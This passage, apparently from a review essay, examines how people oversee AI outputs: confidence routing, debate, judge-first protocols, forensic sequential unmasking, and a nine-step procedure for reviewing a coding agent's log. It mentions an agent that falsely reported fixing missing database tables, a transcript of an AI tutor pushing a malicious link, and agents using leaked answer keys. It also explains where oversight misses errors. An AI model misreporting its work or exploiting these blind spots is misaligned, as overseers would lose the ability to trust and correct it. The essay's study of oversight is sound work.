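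People who saw the paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the whole article. Irons and colleagues suggest this may be because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. The problem was greatest for answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to an animal. Any evidence-only assistance can leave out something the overseer needs. A few lines from a coding agent's log may show that it edited a file, but a reviewer checking whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have also needs to see the rest of the log.

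### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues also tested confidence-based routing. They accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority verdict of the human raters elsewhere. Simple arithmetic shows why this helped. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, and unaided people were right on 71.3% of the other 280:

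(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 ≈ 0.893

The method was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people. It works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and if people do better than the AI when its confidence is low. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

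The team then ran another round in which raters received evidence-only assistance. The raters' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later wave of experiments suggests that practice did matter. Individual raters with no AI help were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Seeing all the AI's output, including its verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% when people worked unaided and 90.5% when they had the evidence. Practised raters without help therefore closed about half the gap between the original 89.3% and the 91.3% reported for evidence-only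 assistance.

The verdicts became more harmful as people improved, which makes sense because the AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences. A rater who had become good at the task lost more by deferring to it. A review process tested once with beginners and then left in place for years could become harmful in the same way.

A more serious limitation of routing for oversight is that people don't see the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. Better help for the raters can't correct the other 125 or so.

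The gain from routing was also much smaller on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project that Jain also led, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on science, logic, long stories, facts and deceptive AI behaviour. On the questions used to test routing, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 49.9% of the time. The best version of routing scored 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

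There was little to gain, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence scores were also a poor way to find those questions. On the questions most relevant to safety, which asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher score. On such tasks, a company that sent only low-confidence cases to its human reviewers would be choosing them more or less at random.

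### Two candidate answers and smaller questions

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of helping people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This is less leading than a single verdict because it shows people that the model is uncertain, and the second answer may be right when the first is wrong.

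On 122 test questions, the two answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. The benefit was also smaller for the majority verdict of several people, whose accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

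People often adopted a suggestion even when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues describe as overreliance. But people did no worse on those questions than they had without help, so it isn't overreliance in the strict sense. Seeing two answers helped people recognise a right one but did little to help them find the AI's mistakes. There were also signs that people anchored on the first answer. The researchers read through the questions that people got wrong despite being shown the right answer, and found that it was often the second suggestion and people had stayed with the first.

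The second method was meant to use people's time more efficiently. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. On 20 questions that required several separate facts, this method got 55% right, compared with 45% for the majority verdict of unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. Over all 122 questions, however, individual accuracy was 26.3%, slightly below the 28.4% that people scored without help.

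The method failed at detecting deception. People had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in each of 17 transcripts. The AI alone judged 14 correctly, the majority of unaided people judged 9 correctly, and using the smaller questions produced no correct judgments.

One of the transcripts shows why. In it, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered every question correctly without noticing the link. Seventeen transcripts are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but any AI that decides which questions its overseer will answer can leave out the one that matters, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

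### One argument for each side

An overseer who sees a case for each answer doesn't know which one the AI prefers, and may notice a flaw in one argument by reading the other. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that verdict was right. Overall, people who read both arguments did no better than those who had read the Wikipedia passages.

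The arguments for the wrong side could be very convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim gave his rank as third, and its argument against gave it as fifth. A reader without another source could not tell which number ChatGPT had invented. Sometimes ChatGPT gave the same answer twice instead of arguing for the wrong side, which was a useful clue that a model better at following instructions would not have provided.

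Recchia and colleagues tested a similar idea in their preliminary experiment with 192 participants. Half talked freely to a chatbot and were right 69% of the time. The other half first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time. Neither group did better than the chatbot alone (75%), and with only four questions per person, chance could easily account for the difference between the groups. In an exploratory analysis in their extended version, the two-sided arguments did help on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This fits the results of Si and colleagues, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison and there were few such questions.

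In DeepMind's experiment, showing people two opposing write-ups neither helped nor harmed them significantly, whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that this group had about twice as much to read as any other, so people may have ignored most of it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides. The result is therefore poor evidence against debate in general, but it shows that just printing two opposing arguments is not enough to help people.

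### Debates with human judges

In a full *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers over several rounds, responding to each other, and then a judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally capable opponent looking for its flaws.

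Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. In the best-known success for debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read, and human judges were right 88% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, more often than after a consultancy.

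Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct people's false beliefs. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One was the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, which some people wrongly believe never existed. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge recorded an answer, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

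After the debate, the share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to oversee AI.

There were only two statements to choose from, so people who started with a false belief would have improved to about 50% just by becoming completely unsure and guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate, and 92 people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that a debate can make people doubt a false belief, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth.

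Combining several judges' verdicts by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is encouraging for organisations that can assign several reviewers to an important decision.

Replacing the human judges with AI models is riskier. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

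### Why the results differ

Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments and find that debate worked best when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. A debater who quotes the text gives the judge new evidence, and an opponent can point out what the quotation leaves out. When the judge already has the same information as the debaters, debate has not consistently done better than letting the judge answer without a debate.

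For debate to help, the debaters must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that Carro and colleagues cite. This may explain the disappointing result at DeepMind. Jain and colleagues tested opposing arguments on the sentences where the AI was less accurate than people, so people had little to learn from it.

A debate can lead to more accurate judgments than a deliberately unreliable adviser does and still be worse than accepting an ordinary AI's answer. In a typical consultancy, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. An AI that gives its own best answer is much harder to beat as a baseline. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a person who always believed the chatbot would have scored 75%, more than people achieved after reading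 both arguments.

The main advantage of debate is that hiding the AI's preferred answer prevents people from deferring to it when it is wrong, but this also prevents them from deferring when it is right. The judge must instead rely on the strength of the arguments, which may depend on how well each debater writes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that an argument's style can shift human judges towards one side, whether or not that side is right.

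These conditions suggest where debate could help someone who oversees an AI agent. A reviewer has access to the agent's log but may not have time to read it, so much of it is hidden in practice. A second AI assigned to dispute the agent's report could search the log for lines that contradict it. In the case of the missing database tables, it might have pointed to the code that discarded every instruction beginning with a comment. The reviewer could then have checked that code without deciding which AI argued better. None of these debate experiments used an agent's log, so it is unknown how often a critic would find the important line or raise a false alarm.

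## When to show it: judging first and keeping judgments separate

An overseer who plans to read an AI's report can choose when to read it. A judge-first protocol requires the overseer to study the evidence and record a judgment before reading the report. Psychologists tried a version of this on witnesses in the 1980s, and forensic scientists later based a laboratory procedure on the same principle.

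### Recalling the face before seeing the composite

Davies and Jenkins tested the idea in one of their 1985 experiments with a filmed shoplifter. People answered questions about the thief's features either before or after they saw a composite. Sporer and colleagues report that the misleading composite did much less harm to people who had answered first. The original report gave no group sizes or exact percentages, so it is hard to say how much less.

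Gibling and Davies (1988) tried a fuller version with 194 people. They took witnesses mentally back through the event in a *guided memory interview* and showed them slides of the crime scene. This greatly reduced the harm from a misleading composite but did not remove it.

Sporer and colleagues describe this interview as a step to take before the witness sees the composite. But the original article's title, *Reinstatement of context following exposure to post-event information*, implies that the interview came afterwards. If so, the experiment is better evidence that witnesses can partly recover from a misleading picture than that the interview can protect them in advance.

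*Retrieval Does Not Always Enhance Suggestibility* (LaPaglia and Chan, 2012) provides better evidence that recalling an event first can protect against later misinformation. People watched a video of a theft, then either recalled what they had seen or did an unrelated task. Later, some heard a false detail about the thief's face. Those who had already recalled the face were less susceptible to the false detail, both when they described the thief and when they saw a lineup that included him.

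That article's title alludes to earlier results that point the other way. In *Recalling a witnessed event increases eyewitness suggestibility*, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found that answering questions about an event straight afterwards made people more likely to accept false details about it later. They suggest that being tested made people learn the false details better and made the memories they had just recalled easier to disrupt.

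Recall may therefore protect memory for a face but not for a sequence of events, which is what an agent's log records. An overseer who watches an agent work, sums up the work from memory and then reads the agent's report could end up remembering the report's version. It is safer to write the judgment down with the log open, and to reopen the log when the report differs from the judgment.

### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

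A well-known objection to asking witnesses to describe a face early is that describing it may make them worse at recognizing it, an effect psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were worse at picking him from a lineup. Later studies found smaller effects, and some found none.

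*Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) settled much of the dispute. Laboratories in ten countries used the original 44-second video and eight-face lineup. Half the participants spent five minutes describing the robber, and the other half listed countries and their capitals.

The organisers meant to repeat the main experiment of 1990, but they put two of the tasks in the wrong order. When a laboratory noticed, they decided to run the study in both orders, which let them test the effect of timing. The table shows how many percentage points lower the rate of correct picks was among people who had described the robber.

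| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Drop in 1990 | Drop in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute puzzle, lineup | 31 | 22 | 4.0 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| Video, 20-minute puzzle, description, lineup | 22 | 25 | 16.3 (12.1 to 20.5) |

Describing the robber immediately after the video did little harm, while describing him after a delay and just before the lineup did a lot. The second order both adds a delay before the description and removes the delay after it, so the study can't show which change matters. If the harm comes from going straight from a description to a lineup, it should rarely affect real witnesses, but it could affect most of them if it comes from waiting before giving a description.

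Some of the harm may come from caution. When people who had described the robber made a mistake, they were less likely to pick the wrong person and more likely to refuse to pick anyone. Every lineup included the culprit, as in the 2005 experiment with composites, so the study can't separate caution from damaged memory.

For police, this still favours taking a description early. A loss of about four points is small compared with the mix-ups that misleading composites caused in the experiments by Davies and his colleagues, although the loss applies to every witness who gives a description and only some will ever see a misleading composite. Describing first is less risky for an overseer, because a log is already in words.

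### Sequential unmasking

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. Once the examiners had seen Mayfield's prints, they began to find the same features in the blurred print from Madrid. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) notes that the FBI's laboratory moved towards a stricter order of work at least partly in response.

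The best-known version of such an order is *sequential unmasking*, which Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed for DNA testing. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or mixed with other people's, so analysts have to use judgment. If they already know the suspect's profile, they may resolve the doubtful parts in its favour. The procedure works like this:

1. A case manager, who knows the facts of the case, decides what to test and how. The analyst doesn't learn about confessions, eyewitnesses or the suspect's history.
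2. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. This means listing the genetic variants in it, estimating how many people contributed and judging whether the test missed anything.
3. The analyst records which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
4. The case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim. The analyst works out what is left over and updates the record.
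5. The laboratory calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population.
6. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and compare it with what is already on record.

The third step does much of the work, because it commits the analyst to a standard before anyone knows whether the suspect meets it.

The original procedure let analysts change their first interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they documented the change. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) thought this too permissive. Documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They cite an FBI study of fingerprint examiners in which an examiner who made a wrong identification had made substantial revisions after seeing the suspect's print.

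But forbidding all changes would be a mistake too, because the comparison sometimes exposes an oversight. Dror and colleagues suggest several compromises. A laboratory could limit the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have them rate their confidence in each part beforehand. Examiners could then revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but the laboratory would either require a blind check by a colleague before they changed a confident one or forbid the change.

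### Whether examiners need it, and whether it works

In the letters that followed the 2008 proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with the principle but pointed out that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that people in many fields see what they expect to see, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune.

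Brent Ostrum then reviewed the studies they had cited and found them weaker than the reply implied. Several tested only students. A study of 180 mental health experts found no significant bias. Two studies tested qualified fingerprint examiners, but with only five and six participants. The misleading context mostly pushed those examiners towards saying that prints didn't match, a bias that would not have implicated Mayfield.

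*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to the use of AI. People compared a criminal's face with three candidates that a face-recognition system had supposedly found. The researchers assigned the system's similarity scores at random, yet people thought that candidates with higher scores looked more like the criminal. They made the same mistake with candidates who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. In the task with scores, 74% of participants identified a candidate as the criminal, although all the candidates were innocent. Some people would have picked a face without the scores, so bias can't account for all of those errors.

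There is evidence that people need protection, but few studies have directly tested whether a particular order of work protects them. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) did so with 308 people, most of them new to the task. They read about a fictional man who had served time for rape and filled in a standard four-item scale that predicts reoffending. The researchers then told everyone the correct result, a below-average risk, and asked how closely they would follow it in their final assessment.

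One group read only the facts that the scale required. A second also read irrelevant details about the case before using the scale, and a third read those details after using it but before giving a final assessment. The irrelevant details pulled assessments away from the scale's result, and reading them later didn't reduce this effect. The researchers calculated that the data were about six times as likely if the timing made no difference as if later exposure reduced the bias.

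Two defenders of sequential unmasking, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, objected that the procedure calls for withholding irrelevant information, not just delaying it. They also pointed out that real experts aren't told the correct score. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders usually have to read the whole file, so withholding is often impossible. They gave everyone the correct score so that all three groups would start from the same point. They accept that the full procedure includes other safeguards and that future tests should use experts.

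The objections are fair, but the result is still a useful warning for overseers. The third group made their final assessments after seeing the misleading information, so the procedure gave those assessments no real protection. The participants also hadn't first formed their own view, because they had only filled in a scale and been told the answer. Sequencing protects what a person records before exposure, but an organisation loses that record if it keeps only the final verdict.

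### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known early test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. They borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where it means interrupting a routine so that people have to think. In their experiment, 199 people made choices about the nutritional content of meals. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, in another they had to ask for the suggestion, and in a third they had to wait for it. The experiment compared these designs with ordinary AI explanations and with no AI.

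As a group, the forcing designs made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. But the designs that reduced this reliance most also got the worst ratings. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Both findings matter to employers, because reviewers who dislike a procedure will look for ways around it, such as by typing a token first answer.

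*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), tests the effect of timing. People judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgment.

Professionals may react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others saw them only after recording a provisional reading. Those who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

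In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change of criterion than a gain in sensitivity. The radiologists became more willing to reject the AI's advice but showed no sign of getting better at choosing which advice to reject. That could still help a safety reviewer who mainly needs to catch errors, but in a clinic whose AI is usually right, it could lead radiologists to misdiagnose some patients.

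Some of the experiments described earlier also had people judge first, though the purpose was to measure changes of mind. The freelancers who studied law and surgery with GPT-4 gave a probability before they saw its answer, and they still became surer of its wrong answers. People who rated news headlines before seeing an AI's verdict still moved towards false verdicts. Judging first didn't prevent these shifts, but it may have reduced them, since neither experiment included a group that skipped the first rating for comparison.

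### Where to put a summary

Overseers of AI agents usually see a summary first because the software puts it at the top. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of moving the summary. Their 278 participants were shoppers rather than overseers. Each imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend, and rated each product three times on a five-point scale.

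People first rated a product after reading the seller's description. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and rated the product again. Finally, they saw whichever they had missed and gave a last rating. The researchers rewrote each Amazon summary into a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The summary and the reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

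The table shows how far a summary moved people's opinion of a product in its own direction. The figures come from the study's statistical model and apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the reviews | 0.30 points | 1.48 points |
| Shown after the reviews | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

A summary had roughly twice as much influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, 46% of attitude ratings didn't change after people read the summary, compared with 23% after they read the reviews.

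Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring, but part of it can be explained without bias. Someone who has already read reviews learns less from a summary of reviews, so they have good reason to change their mind less. The results also suggest that people who read both sources can recover from a bad summary, because the reviews kept their influence even when people read them second.

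The greater danger is that people stop after the summary. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people were less likely to click on search results when an AI summary appeared above them. A reviewer who reads an agent's report and stops there never sees the log, which could have corrected it. If the log comes first, a reviewer who stops early has at least seen some evidence.

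The participants also ranked the seller's description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They ranked the reviews well ahead of the summary, and some wrote that they trusted people over AI. Yet in about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the reverse error in only about 5% of cases.

The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and "helpful" isn't quite the same as "influential". A summary shown first can also sway reviewers more easily, because only the seller's description has shaped their opinion by then. Even so, people who call an AI summary unhelpful may be following it. Warnings to distrust AI would do little for these reviewers, because they believe they already distrust it. If they recorded their opinion before reading the summary, they could see how far it had moved.

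### Writing the criteria first

Fully judging each output first may be impractical when there are hundreds to check. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people instead decide what a good answer must contain and leave the AI to look for it in the outputs. The paper's prototype is for comparing AI systems that write long answers to questions.

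The human expert reads some of the answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. The expert highlights anything that seems important or writes a short note about it. In the paper's example, about avocado farming in Mexico, the note is about a rise in crime as avocados became popular. The expert marks each point as something a good answer must have, should have or should avoid. An AI model turns the note into a standard question only after these steps, and the expert can edit the question.

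Next, the tool shows which answers the AI marked as addressing the question, with quotes and a grade from 1 to 5. If the question is so narrow that it misses good answers, or so broad that every answer passes, the expert can reword it. The AI then checks all the answers against all the questions and ranks the systems.

This resembles the step in which a DNA analyst records what would include or exclude a suspect, but the separation is less complete. The expert draws up the criteria while reading AI-written answers, so they can easily miss a point that every system missed. After seeing the ranking, the expert can also change the weights until the ranking fits their impression of which system is best. A rule like the one Dror and colleagues proposed, requiring a record of each late change and the reason for it, would make that harder to do unknowingly.

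Dietz describes the design and its rationale but reports no test with users. The design is a plausible way to stop reviewers from rubber-stamping an AI's verdicts, but they could start rubber-stamping the AI's wording of their notes or its claims about which answers match.

### What a first judgment costs

Judging before seeing the AI's report can take longer. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they had to record a provisional reading, but an X-ray is a single image that they would have examined anyway. An overseer with a log of several thousand lines may rely on the report to know where to look. Reading such a log without help could take more time than the agent saved.

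Reviewers can also become defensive about an answer once they have recorded it. The radiologists' reluctance to ask a colleague is a worrying sign of this, because another opinion is most useful when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. One remedy is to have a second person compare the reviewer's judgment with the AI's and look into the differences, so that the first reviewer doesn't have to decide whether to back down.

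The most serious problem arises when the task is beyond the reviewer. Suppose that an AI system answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 90 right. A reviewer answers the same questions without seeing its answers, and someone then investigates every disagreement. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the number of disagreements is

100 × [0.9 × (1 − *r*) + 0.1 × *r*]

where *r* is the reviewer's accuracy. The second term counts the AI's errors that the comparison exposes.

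| Reviewer's accuracy | Disagreements to investigate | AI errors among them (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 9 |
| 70% | 34 | 7 |
| 53% | about 48 | about 5 |

A reviewer who is as accurate as the AI exposes nine of its ten errors, and half of their disagreements are worth investigating. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time is much less accurate than the AI but still useful. At 53% accuracy, about where GPT-4's freelance reviewers started, comparing the reviewer's answers with the AI's is almost worthless, because picking 48 questions at random would turn up nearly as many errors.

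If the reviewer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, comparing their judgments exposes fewer errors at every level. When the reviewer's first judgment is close to a guess, their time is better spent on another form of help, such as quoted evidence, than on recording that judgment.

### A review procedure for an agent's log

The case of the missing database tables, in which a coding agent wrongly reported a fix, illustrates how a reviewer might combine these ideas. The steps below are for a reviewer who can read code and a task important enough to justify perhaps an hour's work.

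1. Before reading anything the agent wrote, the reviewer lists what would count as success and failure. After a restart, the server must report no missing tables, the tables must exist in the database, and the agent must not have deleted any data. *Borrowed from DNA testing.*
2. The software hides the agent's final message, along with its plan and its comments on its own work. The commands, their output and the changes to files stay visible. *Borrowed from DNA testing, where a case manager does the filtering.*
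3. The reviewer tests the result directly by restarting the server. In this case the same errors would reappear at once, whatever the report claimed. *Borrowed from ordinary software testing.*
4. The reviewer searches the log for lines that bear on each item in the list, and reads the surrounding lines as well. *Tested on overseers, but only for short facts and documents, where people who saw passages caught more errors than people who saw an AI's explanation.*
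5. The reviewer also reads a random sample of the agent's other actions, in case the list left something out. *Untested.*
6. The reviewer records a verdict on each item, with a confidence rating and the lines that support it. *Tested on people with AI advice, who resisted wrong advice better but sometimes resisted right advice too. The confidence rating comes from forensic science.*
7. The reviewer opens the agent's report, plan and comments, and compares them with the log in both directions. Each claim needs a matching action, and each important action should appear in the report. *Untested.*
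8. If the report changes the reviewer's mind, the reviewer records the change and cites the line of the log that justifies it. Before the reviewer drops a confident objection, a colleague who hasn't read the report checks it. *Borrowed from the 2015 proposal for forensic laboratories, which offered no test of this rule.*
9. The reviewer passes on both the first and the final verdict, so that whoever approves the work can see any doubts that the report removed. *Untested.*

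The second step has a drawback, because an agent's comments sometimes reveal misconduct that its actions don't, such as using a leaked answer key. The reviewer therefore reads the comments in the seventh step.

Few organisations could carry out all nine steps for every task. A reviewer with ten minutes could do the first, third and sixth: write down what success would look like, test the result, and record a verdict before opening the report. In the database case, those three steps would have been enough to catch the false claim.
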